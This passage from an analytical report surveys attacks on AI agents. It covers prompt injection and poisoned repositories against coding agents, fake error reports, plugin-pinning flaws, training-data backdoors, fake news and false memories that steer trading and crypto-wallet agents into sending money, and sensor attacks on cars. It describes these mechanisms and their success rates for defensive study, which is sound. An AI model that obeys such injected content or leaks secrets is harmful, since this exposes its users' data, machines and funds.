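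Better models also lower p. According to Schneier, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. If p fell from 2% to 0.2% in the example, the attack would need 50,000 agents to break even, so use would have to grow tenfold to restore the attacker's position. Progress is uneven, though, and success rates against three variants of GPT-5.6 in the same test ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%. The setting also affects p. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment, but succeeded on the first try 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A fixed test can also understate p. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) discusses the August 2026 attack on Claude Code, which reportedly worked 80% of the time against a defence that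 had just achieved a perfect score.

The concentration that raises N also lets a vendor protect all its customers at once. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opened, which closed the hole Paul had found. Suppose the $5,000 web page reaches 1,000 new agents a day. The criminal needs five days to break even, and if the vendor blocks the page after three, he loses $2,000 and has to pay for a new attack. Large attacks are hard to hide, which makes a quick response more likely. Central patching works less well against thefts that finish within hours, and it can't fix a combination of tools that a customer put together.

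### What would tell these views apart

The number of attacks will probably rise under either view, because there are more agents to attack. Better evidence would be the number of attempts per agent in use and the share of cybercrime income that comes from hijacked AI. If the profit argument is right, both should rise as agents gain access to money and passwords, and attackers should concentrate on popular products even where less popular ones are easier to fool. If the sceptics are right, attempts per agent should stay flat or fall as models improve, and most should remain crude copies of one another. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found such copying in web pages, where 54 templates made up 95% of cases.

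Prices on criminal markets might settle the question sooner. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a Russian market for attack tools and warned that nobody had measured the factors behind attackers' economic decisions. Without such measurements, v and c are hard to estimate for AI. If working attacks on particular agents sold steadily, that would be good evidence that buyers expect to make money from the attacks.

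## Experiments on AI coding tools

Researchers have made AI coding agents leak secrets, delete files and install backdoors, with attack success rates from zero to 100%. Much of this variation depends on how much the attacker knows about the target and whether they can retry repeatedly.

### Instructions hidden in bug reports and pull requests

Attacks posted in public do badly against strong models. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, replayed 43 prompt injections they had found on GitHub, nearly all of them in bug reports and similar requests. They tested five models, each in the role of the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, such as one that sorts new reports. The models' tools were mock-ups that recorded each call without executing it. An attack counted as a success only if the model carried out the hidden instruction and didn't take the same action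 when the researchers removed the hidden text.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never complied. The smallest and fastest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). It followed four of the eight attempts to forge the agent's verdict, for example by dictating a label, but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Luna's compliance matters because small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that has to process every new report.

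Resistance sometimes meant that the model returned no answer, as happened in 22 of Opus's 43 runs and 16 of Sonnet's. An outsider who can't hijack such an agent may still be able to stop it from handling a particular report.

Skilled people who can retry do better than this against strong models. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In the coding scenarios, they wrote text for one place an outsider might control, such as a code comment or the description of a pull request (a proposed change to the code). They succeeded in 2.51% of these attempts. Across all types of agent, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

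The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the organisers treat the rates as an upper bound on what a single injection can do. The bound isn't strict, because in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to hide the attack. In those scenarios, an attack that made the agent leak a password would have counted as a failure if the agent then told the user about it.

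Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, were also the most reusable. They succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when the organisers tried them on the other models. Attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A criminal who wants to reach many kinds of agent might therefore do best to develop attacks against the one that is hardest to beat.

### Repositories with malicious code inside

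An attacker who controls a whole repository can put malicious code in a file that the agent will run as part of its job, so he doesn't have to persuade the model to follow an instruction. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put such code in 20 real projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks in them. An attack counted as successful if a planted secret reached a mock server.

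The attack's success rate varied widely with what the user asked Codex to do. Over 1,920 runs, split evenly between four tasks, the attack succeeded 45.5% of the time when the user asked Codex to run the project's tests, 24.9% when the task was to install the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature, and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Running the tests executes the poisoned file directly, while fixing a bug involves reading and changing selected parts of the code. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

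A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have run the malicious code, so the 45.5% figure doesn't show that agents are easier to fool than people. Codex sometimes noticed the problem, which a hurried person might not. The larger change is probably that agents make running a stranger's code so easy that people do it more often.

Tuning the attack to its target raises the success rate considerably. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches an agent do a task, works out which code the task will run, and hides the malicious part where an AI reviewer is least likely to suspect it. If the agent notices, the system uses the agent's reasoning to improve the disguise and tries again. The attack succeeded in 384 of 536 cases (71.6%). The rate was 64.7% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and between 73% and 75% for Codex, OpenClaw and DeepSeek's agent. Planting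 a backdoor worked in 96% of cases, including every case on Claude Code, while stealing data and deleting files each worked in a little over half.

Those 384 successes took 3,855 trials, so only about one trial in ten worked. An attacker can practise on his own copy of the agent, so the 71.6% is more relevant if he knows what the victim will ask the agent to do. He usually won't know, but he could sensibly guess "install this and run the tests".

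The poisoned repositories also worked on agents they hadn't been tuned for, with average success rates from 36% for backdoors to 63% for file deletion. Changing an agent's model moved the average by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the software around the model moved it by less than 10. Newer models were sometimes much less vulnerable, and the attacks succeeded about half as often on GLM-5.3 as on GLM-5.2.

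### Tool descriptions and instruction files

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each tool comes with a written description. *MCPTox* (2025) examines "tool poisoning", in which an attacker puts instructions in that description. The agent reads the description while planning, before it uses the tool. In one of the four attacks tried in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), the description contained an instruction to read the code editor's configuration file first. Attackers can't simply reuse ordinary prompt injections, which worked far less often when *MCPTox* moved them into tool descriptions.

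Agents also read files of standing instructions that come with a project. They have good reason to obey these files, which makes the files attractive to attackers. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), ordinary indirect prompt injection succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. When the attack was placed in the standing instructions, the rate rose to 63.3% of 30 cases for Codex but was 13.3% for Claude Code. Claude Code's low rate is less impressive because it completed only about 37% of the legitimate tasks under attack, roughly half of Codex's share.

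Undisguised instructions often fail where refined ones succeed. Like *AutoRedClaw*, *IterInject* (2026) targeted Claude Code, and it set nine goals for its attacks. A direct instruction achieved one goal, while repeated refinement with feedback achieved five. The five were all three information leaks and two of the three one-off actions, such as running a command. Refinement achieved none of the three lasting changes to files. *SkillJect* (2026) found a similar contrast with "skills", the bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. On OpenClaw, the direct version failed against every model, while the optimised version worked.

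### Fake error reports

Error messages are useful to attackers because agents are often expected to respond to them. *MCPXKIT* (2025) gives the example of a weather tool that returns an "error" telling the model to verify its identity with a different tool.

In June 2026 Tenet, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated a more practical version, which it called "agentjacking". It used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website's code contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers send reports to Sentry, so anyone can copy the key and send a false one. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that Tenet formatted its false reports to look like Sentry's advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report and ran the command Tenet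 had put in it.

Tenet claimed an 85% success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and said it had confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets. It also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. The 85% figure combines several agents and comes from a company with a product to sell, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled tests. The attack route is still a serious problem because the attacker needs no access to the victim's repository and the victim only has to make a routine request.

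### A repository with nothing malicious in it

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) shows how an attack can pass through several harmless-looking steps. Hall and Engelbrecht work with 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that pays people to find security flaws in AI.

A developer downloads a project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The agent reads the setup notes and installs the packages they list. When it tries to use the program, it gets an error that names an initialisation command. The agent runs that command, which starts a setup script. The script looks up a text record in the domain name system (the internet's address book, where domain owners can also store short notes) and executes whatever the record contains.

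The attacker owns the domain, and his record contains a command that connects the developer's computer to his server. He can then run commands as the developer, copy passwords and keys, and install a backdoor. Meanwhile, the developer sees two lines reporting a normal setup. The attacker can change the record at any time without touching the repository.

Hall and Engelbrecht argue that every file in the repository would pass a review, which seems generous, since a script that executes whatever a remote server returns is a well-known warning sign. But the agent ran the command without catching this, and a developer asked to approve it would have seen only a routine request to initialise the program. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including anything it downloads. They report one success and no failures, so their demonstration shows that the attack is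 possible but not how reliable it is.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugins for coding agents come from online marketplaces, and a plugin's owner could replace a harmless version with a malicious one after the marketplace has reviewed it. Marketplaces guard against this by "pinning" a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one snapshot of its files. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a way around the pin in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The four agents requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it.

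The agents fetch plugins with git, a program that tracks versions of code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that git lets people give a branch (a separate line of development) a name that looks exactly like a commit hash (the ID of a snapshot of the code), and that git chooses the branch when a name could mean either. A plugin's owner could therefore give a malicious branch the approved snapshot's hash as its name. The agent would install the malicious code and report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different form of the same flaw.

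*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could replace an installed plugin without the victim doing anything. AIR suggests that getting control of a repository isn't very difficult, and says that a malicious skill it had published earlier gave it control of more than 26,000 agents. AIR sells a protected marketplace, so it has an interest in making public ones look dangerous.

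Plugin4Shell is an ordinary software flaw in which the model played no part. The installer fetched the wrong files, and even a model immune to prompt injection would have received them. Under the UK government's test, this is a software vulnerability because any program that installed plugins this way would have it, with or without AI. The fix was an ordinary one-line check that the files match the pin. AI does affect the damage, because a malicious plugin gets the same access as the agent it is added to.

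By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes. Microsoft hadn't fixed Copilot, and Google said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

### The trust prompt

A coding agent may ask the developer whether to trust a project before working in it. Daily AI Bites, a blog, describes tests by the security firm Adversa AI in which a single "yes" let a malicious project run arbitrary code on four major agents. Adversa called this a convention that such agents share rather than a bug in one of them.

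The convention is defensible because building or testing a project has always meant running its author's code, and the developer is in the best position to know where the project came from. But someone who has just downloaded a project to evaluate it can't yet know whether to trust it, and people tend to stop reading a question that appears every time.

The prompt also offers little protection against some of the attacks above. In agentjacking, the malicious text arrives after the prompt, through a service the developer already uses. With Plugin4Shell, the developer reasonably trusted one version of the plugin but received another.

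### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. In "slopsquatting", an attacker registers one of these invented names and waits for a developer or an agent to install it.

The first large study, by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, tested 16 models in 2024. The models generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and about 20% of the packages they recommended didn't exist. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The mistakes were also predictable enough to exploit. When the researchers repeated a set of prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came up every time.

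By asking a model the questions that programmers ask, an attacker can collect package names that the model is likely to invent. In an early experiment, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that models often invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

Those percentages describe models from 2024 or earlier, so applying them to the agents of late 2026 would be a mistake. An agent can look up a package before installing it, and if the name doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent can correct itself. This protects the user only until somebody registers the name, because the lookup and the installation then both succeed. A useful test of current agents would measure how often they install newly registered, unvetted packages.

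Attackers may be able to provoke invented package names instead of waiting for an agent to produce them spontaneously. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies how to do this by planting text in an agent's standing instructions. Tencent (2026) uses the term "ghost dependencies" for a broader group of supply-chain risks arising from the decisions agents make on a user's behalf.

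### Poisoned training data

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and models trained on them produced gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which was more than 20 times as long as the smallest model's. These results are evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

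Anyone can publish 250 files, so the result makes poisoning look much more practical, but it leaves several questions open about coding models. Producing gibberish is simple, whereas a useful coding backdoor would have to make the model write working software with a hidden flaw, in projects the attacker has never seen. The leading coding models are also thought to be much larger than 13 billion parameters, and they go through a lot of further training that might weaken a backdoor. Their developers filter the training data and remove near-duplicates, so some of the 250 files might never reach the model.

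In 2020, Roei Schuster and colleagues showed that poisoned files could plant a backdoor in a code-completion model, making it recommend a weak form of encryption. The 250 figure is not an estimate of how many documents it would take to do this to a modern coding agent.

### Flaws in the code that AI writes

An attacker can also look for vulnerabilities in the software an AI has written instead of attacking the AI itself. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks in which a known type of flaw was possible, and 45% of the answers contained the flaw. Tenzai, another security firm, had five AI coding tools each build the same three applications and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 resulting programs.

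All five tools introduced server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets outsiders use a company's server to contact machines they can't reach directly. None of the 15 applications had protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website uses a visitor's browser to act on another site where the visitor is logged in. Repeated mistakes like these help attackers, who can write one automated search for a flaw and run it against every site they find.

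Escape, a company that tests software security, scanned 5,600 deployed applications built largely with AI and found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, or about one for every three applications. Tenzai's test found between four and five per application. Escape's rate is probably lower because a scan from outside finds only some of the flaws. The number of published vulnerability records traced to AI-written code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, although part of the rise may come from better tracing.

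None of these figures compares AI with human programmers doing the same work, so they can't show that AI writes less secure code than they do. Even at the same rate of flaws, more code means more flaws to find. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked research on generating secure code fifth among AI security priorities.

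Most of these flaws are accidental, but an attacker might be able to make them more likely. *NameTrap* (2026) tests attacks that use variable names, the labels programmers give to pieces of data, to steer agents towards writing vulnerable code.

### What staged tests miss

| Test | Target | Attacker's advantages | Size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakibly and Babo | Five models | None beyond the original text | 43 attacks per model | 0% for four models, 19% for one |
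| Dziemian and colleagues, coding scenarios | 13 models | Saw the conversation, could retry | Part of 271,588 attempts | 2.51% of attempts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex | Controlled the repository | 1,920 runs | 8.6% to 45.5%, depending on the task |
| Yang and colleagues | Four agents | Controlled the repository, knew the task, saw the agent's reasoning, could retry | 536 cases | 71.6% of cases |

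The first and last rows differ so much partly because the attacks do different things and partly because of the effort behind them. The 43 attacks posted on GitHub seem to have taken far less work than those Yang and colleagues' automated system produced. Criminals could build a similar system, so the low rate for today's real attacks may not last. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) similarly argues that motivated attackers with resources may do better than the benchmarks suggest and may never disclose their successes.

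Other features of the tests exaggerate the danger. Each test starts with the agent already looking at the attacker's material, but a real attacker has to get it there, and a poisoned repository does no harm if no one downloads it. The published results are also biased, because a security firm has little reason to write about an attack that failed.

Test conditions also differ from real use. Nakibly and Babo judged each model on a single response, so they could have missed attacks that needed several steps. Companies may run older or smaller models than those researchers test, with different permissions and extra checks. A test usually ends when the secret reaches the attacker's server, but a real thief still has to use the secret before the owner notices the theft and replaces it.

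## Experiments on trading models and agents that handle money

An attacker who fools a trading model still has to find a way to profit from the bad trade, whereas a fooled wallet agent may send the attacker money directly.

### Fake orders

The earlier experiments targeted models that predict prices from numbers. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that read the order book, an exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Traders can add to that list by placing orders, so an attacker can change the model's input without hacking anything. The models averaged the ten best prices on each side, weighting each price p by the number of shares s on offer:

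average = Σ(p × s) / Σs

If traders bid $9.00 for 100 shares and offer 100 at $9.02, the average price, weighted by number of shares, is $9.01. Offering another 100 shares at $9.02 raises it to about $9.013 without any trade. The models used one minute of these averages to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds.

Fake orders for Ford shares, amounting to 0.4% of the shares on the order book, cut one neural network's accuracy from 37% to 7%. The attacker needed about $24,000 of capital to back the orders but lost less than a dollar on average, before fees. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

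These models were already weak, since guessing would have scored 33%. The attacker also had to know both the model and how the market would move during the minute. A more realistic attack used one fixed sequence of orders, prepared on a different model. It caused errors in 12% to 40% of the cases that the target model otherwise got right. The attacks resembled spoofing, in which a trader places orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them. US law has banned spoofing since 2010.

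In the 2020 study *Taking Over the Stock Market*, the attacker alters market data on its way to the trading bot. One small pattern added to the data could steer bots whose models the attacker had never seen. The attack requires no capital, but the attacker has to get access to the data stream.

### Altered posts and headlines

Many trading systems also read text, which can be cheaper to tamper with. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on models that predict share prices partly from tweets. The attacker reposted a genuine tweet with one word changed. In one example, replacing "filled" with "exercised" in a post about the mining company BHP turned a forecast from up to down. The attacks reversed only 12% to 20% of correct forecasts, but an investor using one of the models to trade with $10,000 would have lost an extra $3,200 over about two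 simulated years. The attacker needed access to the model to work out which word to change.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways human readers couldn't see. One method replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so the trading system failed to match the news to the right share. The other added a hidden phrase about heavy losses and layoffs. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, misread 99% of the headlines with replaced letters and 67% of those with hidden text.

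*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a 14-month simulation in which an attacker could tamper with headlines on only one day. The tampering reduced annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 at most. To carry out the attack, someone has to control a headline, as a dishonest editor might. The two tricks used, look-alike letters and hidden text, are fairly simple to counter, because software can convert the letters and delete the hidden text before the model reads anything.

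### Fake news for language-model agents

Newer trading agents use a general language model to read the news and choose trades. Wang and Saxena, whose work on shared news feeds came up earlier, tested such an agent on 15 US shares over about 10,000 decisions. Fake information changed its decision 62% of the time, while conventional prompt injections, such as telling it to ignore its instructions, did so 14% of the time. An agent that resists injected instructions can evidently still act on false news. Two fake reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, worked every time on all 15 shares.

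A story's wording mattered more than its evidence. In a test on one share, the arrest story had no effect once the researchers removed either its source or its urgent phrasing. A filter that blocked stories with these features would also block real breaking news.

The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. Wang and Saxena argue that traders would choose a similar model because news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes, too soon for slower models to use it. Stronger models were also vulnerable. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials with five of the strongest attacks. Fake items labeled as adversarial never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same text worked 46% of the time when it appeared as an ordinary headline. Labeling the attacks in a test can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

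Other experiments found lower success rates. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) describes a system that rewrites fake news in response to the agent's reactions. Of its fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision about trading Bitcoin, but only 26.7% changed the trade. The attack worked less well when the agent also considered historical market data.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested a team of agents that divided up analysis, trading and risk management. Replacing 10% of the news articles with fabricated ones moved 19% to 22% of decisions to the attacker's choice. Adding instructions to 10% of the social media posts moved 24% to 30%. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, so this experiment doesn't support the large advantage that Wang and Saxena found for fake news. Its test was also stricter, since Wang and Saxena counted any change in the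 order as a success.

### From a changed decision to a loss

A trade based on false information can still make money. Wang and Saxena started their agent with $10,000 and ran it for two simulated months in which the shares mostly rose. Repeated fake good news left it $1,309 better off on average than it would have been without the attack, while fake bad news cost it $309.

In the test by Na and colleagues, changing a single decision with fake news or hidden instructions typically had no effect on the value of a $100,000 portfolio. But sustained attacks cut returns over three months by 1.5 to 12.4 percentage points, depending on how the agents shared information.

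In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave an agent $5,000 to trade large technology and other Nasdaq shares for one simulated month. The agent earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with fake news. In another test, a tampered data tool falsely reported a market crash, and the agent bought heavily, then sold everything the next day.

| Experiment | What the attacker changed | Effect | What the attack required |
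|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Orders equal to 0.4% of the shares on Ford's order book | Accuracy fell from 37% to 7% | About $24,000 of capital, with under $1 lost |
| Xie and colleagues | One word in a reposted tweet | Extra loss of $3,200 on $10,000 over two years | A social media account and access to the model |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Headlines on one day | Annual return down 3.67 points on average | Control of a headline |
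| Yan and colleagues | News and social posts for a month | Monthly return of 5.3% instead of 11.6% | Control of the agent's news feed |
| Na and colleagues | 10% of articles or posts | Between a $30 loss and a $4 gain per attempt, on $100,000 | The ability to publish online |
| Wang and Saxena | Repeated fake posts | Between a $309 loss and a $1,309 gain, on $10,000 | Under $0.01 per post |

These simulations replayed historical prices, which the agent's trades could not change. They can estimate a victim's losses but can't show whether an attacker would profit.

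### How a false memory becomes a payment

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) first replied to an ElizaOS agent on X and asked it to send 0.001 ether, a cryptocurrency, to "my other account". The agent sent the ether, which was real money. Marking replies as data and warning the model about malicious requests stopped this attack, so the researchers attacked the agent's memory instead.

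The attacker first sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service. The message contained an invented conversation in the format of ElizaOS's own records, including the output that the attacker wanted the agent to produce for a future transfer, with his address as the recipient. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message.

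ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and platforms. When a user on X asked the agent to transfer ether, the software retrieved a conversation the attacker had invented and put it in the model's prompt. The model copied the attacker's address from that conversation, and the wallet tool sent the payment there. The researchers ran this attack on a test network, where the coins have no value.

Patlan and colleagues built a set of simulated crypto tasks to measure how often such attacks work. The table gives the attack success rates for trading tasks.

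| Model | Instructions in a tool's output | False memory | False memory, with the agent told to ask for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.5% | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 96.2% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1% | 78.7% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.8% | 73.9% | 35.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always ignored instructions in a tool's output, but it acted on false memories nearly as often as its predecessor did, probably because an agent has to rely on its own history to do its job. Telling agents to get the user's confirmation before a transaction roughly halved the success rate of false memories, but it also left some agents unable to complete most legitimate tasks. Under that rule, GPT-4o completed 11 of 78 legitimate trading tasks, down from 68.

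The researchers inserted the false memories directly, so these rates don't reflect how hard it is to plant them. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Dishonest sellers and web pages

A shopping agent has to read what sellers write, and a dishonest seller can profit from a sale that looks ordinary. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents order food from restaurants' agents. The restaurants can use psychological pressure, fake credentials or prompt injection, and the experiment varies how many competitors they face. Fake credentials, like fake financial news, may be especially hard to filter out because they contain no instructions.

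Sellers' agents are vulnerable too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a rival changed how market data was presented to a pricing agent, including the formatting of numbers and the order in which competitors appeared. The agent's prices shifted even though all the figures were still correct, so checking them would not have exposed the attack.

Web pages can also make an agent give away its user's details. Patlan and colleagues tested Browser-Use, an agent that operates a web browser, on nine tasks from a collection that includes shopping and travel sites. Without added defences, malicious web content and false memories each exposed the user's name, birth date and address more than 80% of the time. Security warnings in the agent's instructions largely stopped the web attack, but the false memories still worked in some cases.

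### What carries over to investment firms

Most investment firms would be harder to attack than these test systems, and few of them let AI place trades. According to the investment blog klementoninvesting, hedge funds usually feed such models with Twitter data or news from official sources, so an attacker would have to hack the feed. This argument is good for official news but weak for Twitter, now X, where anyone can post. Hackers can also compromise official sources, as in April 2013, when they took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

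Keeping a model private helps protect it, though perhaps less than firms hope. Fake orders that Goldblum and colleagues designed to fool one model also fooled others. But those models all used the same kind of input, whereas a real firm's model may use data that an outsider can't guess.

Trade limits and human approval work best against large, obvious mistakes. A limit can stop an agent from investing all its money because of one headline, and a person who has to approve the order can look for a second source. Neither helps when an attack makes the system miss a trade, as the look-alike letters could, because there is no order to check. The system that Rizvani and colleagues attacked also stayed profitable, so its owner might never suspect an attack.

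The attacker's biggest problem is probably making a profit, since he has to trade with his own money and manipulating the market is illegal. Some people accept those risks. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a case in which people bet on a fall in Farmland Partners' share price, then published a fake report about the company. A saboteur who only wants a firm to lose money doesn't need to trade, but the simulations suggest he couldn't count on causing a loss.

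### Why crypto agents are easier to rob

The ElizaOS attack required no capital, brokerage account or knowledge of the market, and on a real blockchain the payment would have been final. Real money has also been stolen from AI-run wallets, as in the Grok and Bankr thefts. Patlan and colleagues suggest restricting payments to a list of approved addresses, but this is inconvenient for people who often pay new recipients. A payment limit would not remove the false memory, which could redirect further payments until somebody found and deleted it.

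## Experiments on self-driving vehicles, drones and robots

Researchers have fooled cars, drones and robot arms with printed patterns, lasers, false radio signals and written notes. Many of these attacks worked almost every time on research software, but results on commercial products were more mixed.

### From sensor readings to movement

Before a self-driving car steers or brakes, it has to identify the objects around it, find its own position on a map and plan a path. An attacker can change the scene in front of the sensors, send false signals to a sensor, or break into the software through a wireless connection. Fooling one sensor often isn't enough, because later steps may correct the error. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces how hiding an object from a lidar can end in a collision. For that to happen, the attack has to keep working in frame after frame at close range,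 and the car has to rely on its lidar over its other sensors.

### Hiding road signs from commercial cars

To hide a sign, researchers usually design stickers that fool a publicly available sign-recognition model and hope they also fool the private model in a real car. Papers on three such attacks reported success rates of 19%, 46% and 90% against models other than the one used to design the stickers.

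Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, recreated these three attacks and tested them on four recent production cars. They drove each car at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign, starting about 50 metres away. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each. Of these, 28 never worked, and the other two, which both hid a stop sign from the same car, worked every time. That car still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

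Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason. They showed each parked car a sign for as little as one second, removed it, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars continued to register the sign until they had passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Laboratory studies usually report the average success rate over many video frames, which can be high even if the car detects the sign once.

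Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack works in each stretch with probability x, and the stretches are independent, then:

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

The second formula is the same as the one for repeated prompt injection attempts, with stretches of road in place of tries. At x = 50% and m = 5, an attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but gets a fake one accepted 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to printed signs they had measured outdoors. The average success rate of one hiding attack dropped from 57% to 7%, even though the attacker knew everything about the model.

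Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, while the car on which two attacks worked had it. Another likely reason is that a pattern tuned to a public model often fails on a manufacturer's private one. Maps don't explain the failures, because no map would have listed temporary signs on a car-park roof.

The slow approach in the test also favoured the cars. At 8 km/h, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under four seconds at 48 km/h, so it had many more chances to spot the sign. Three runs per combination is also very few, because an attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all three runs in 42% of such tests. Still, the attacks failed in 84 of 90 runs, which is good evidence that they rarely carry over to commercial cars.

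### Showing cars a fake sign

Faking a sign appears to be much easier than hiding one, as the formulas predict. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like street art or advertising but that a model classifies as a particular sign. They drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario. In 97% of the drives, the dashboard or central screen showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% mistook the pictures for real signs.

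Both studies judged success by what the car displayed to its driver. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where a car stopped for a fake stop sign in all ten runs. A false speed limit on a dashboard is mostly a nuisance if a person is driving, but it could cause a rear-end collision if the car obeys it on a motorway.

### Lasers aimed at a lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) builds on earlier work in which researchers sent their own pulses into the sensor to create points where nothing existed. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes how an attacker can also hide real objects by sending strong false echoes that seem to come from very close to the sensor. The lidar keeps only the strongest echo, then discards it for being too close, so the real object goes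 undetected. A cruder method floods the sensor with rapid pulses and doesn't require precise timing.

Until recently, researchers had shown lidar spoofing attacks only on vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less, from at most 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, extended these limits to 60 km/h and about 110 metres. Their roadside device uses an infrared camera to find the vehicle's lidar and a motor to keep the attack laser aimed at it.

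On a private test road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. At 60 km/h, the flooding attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time.

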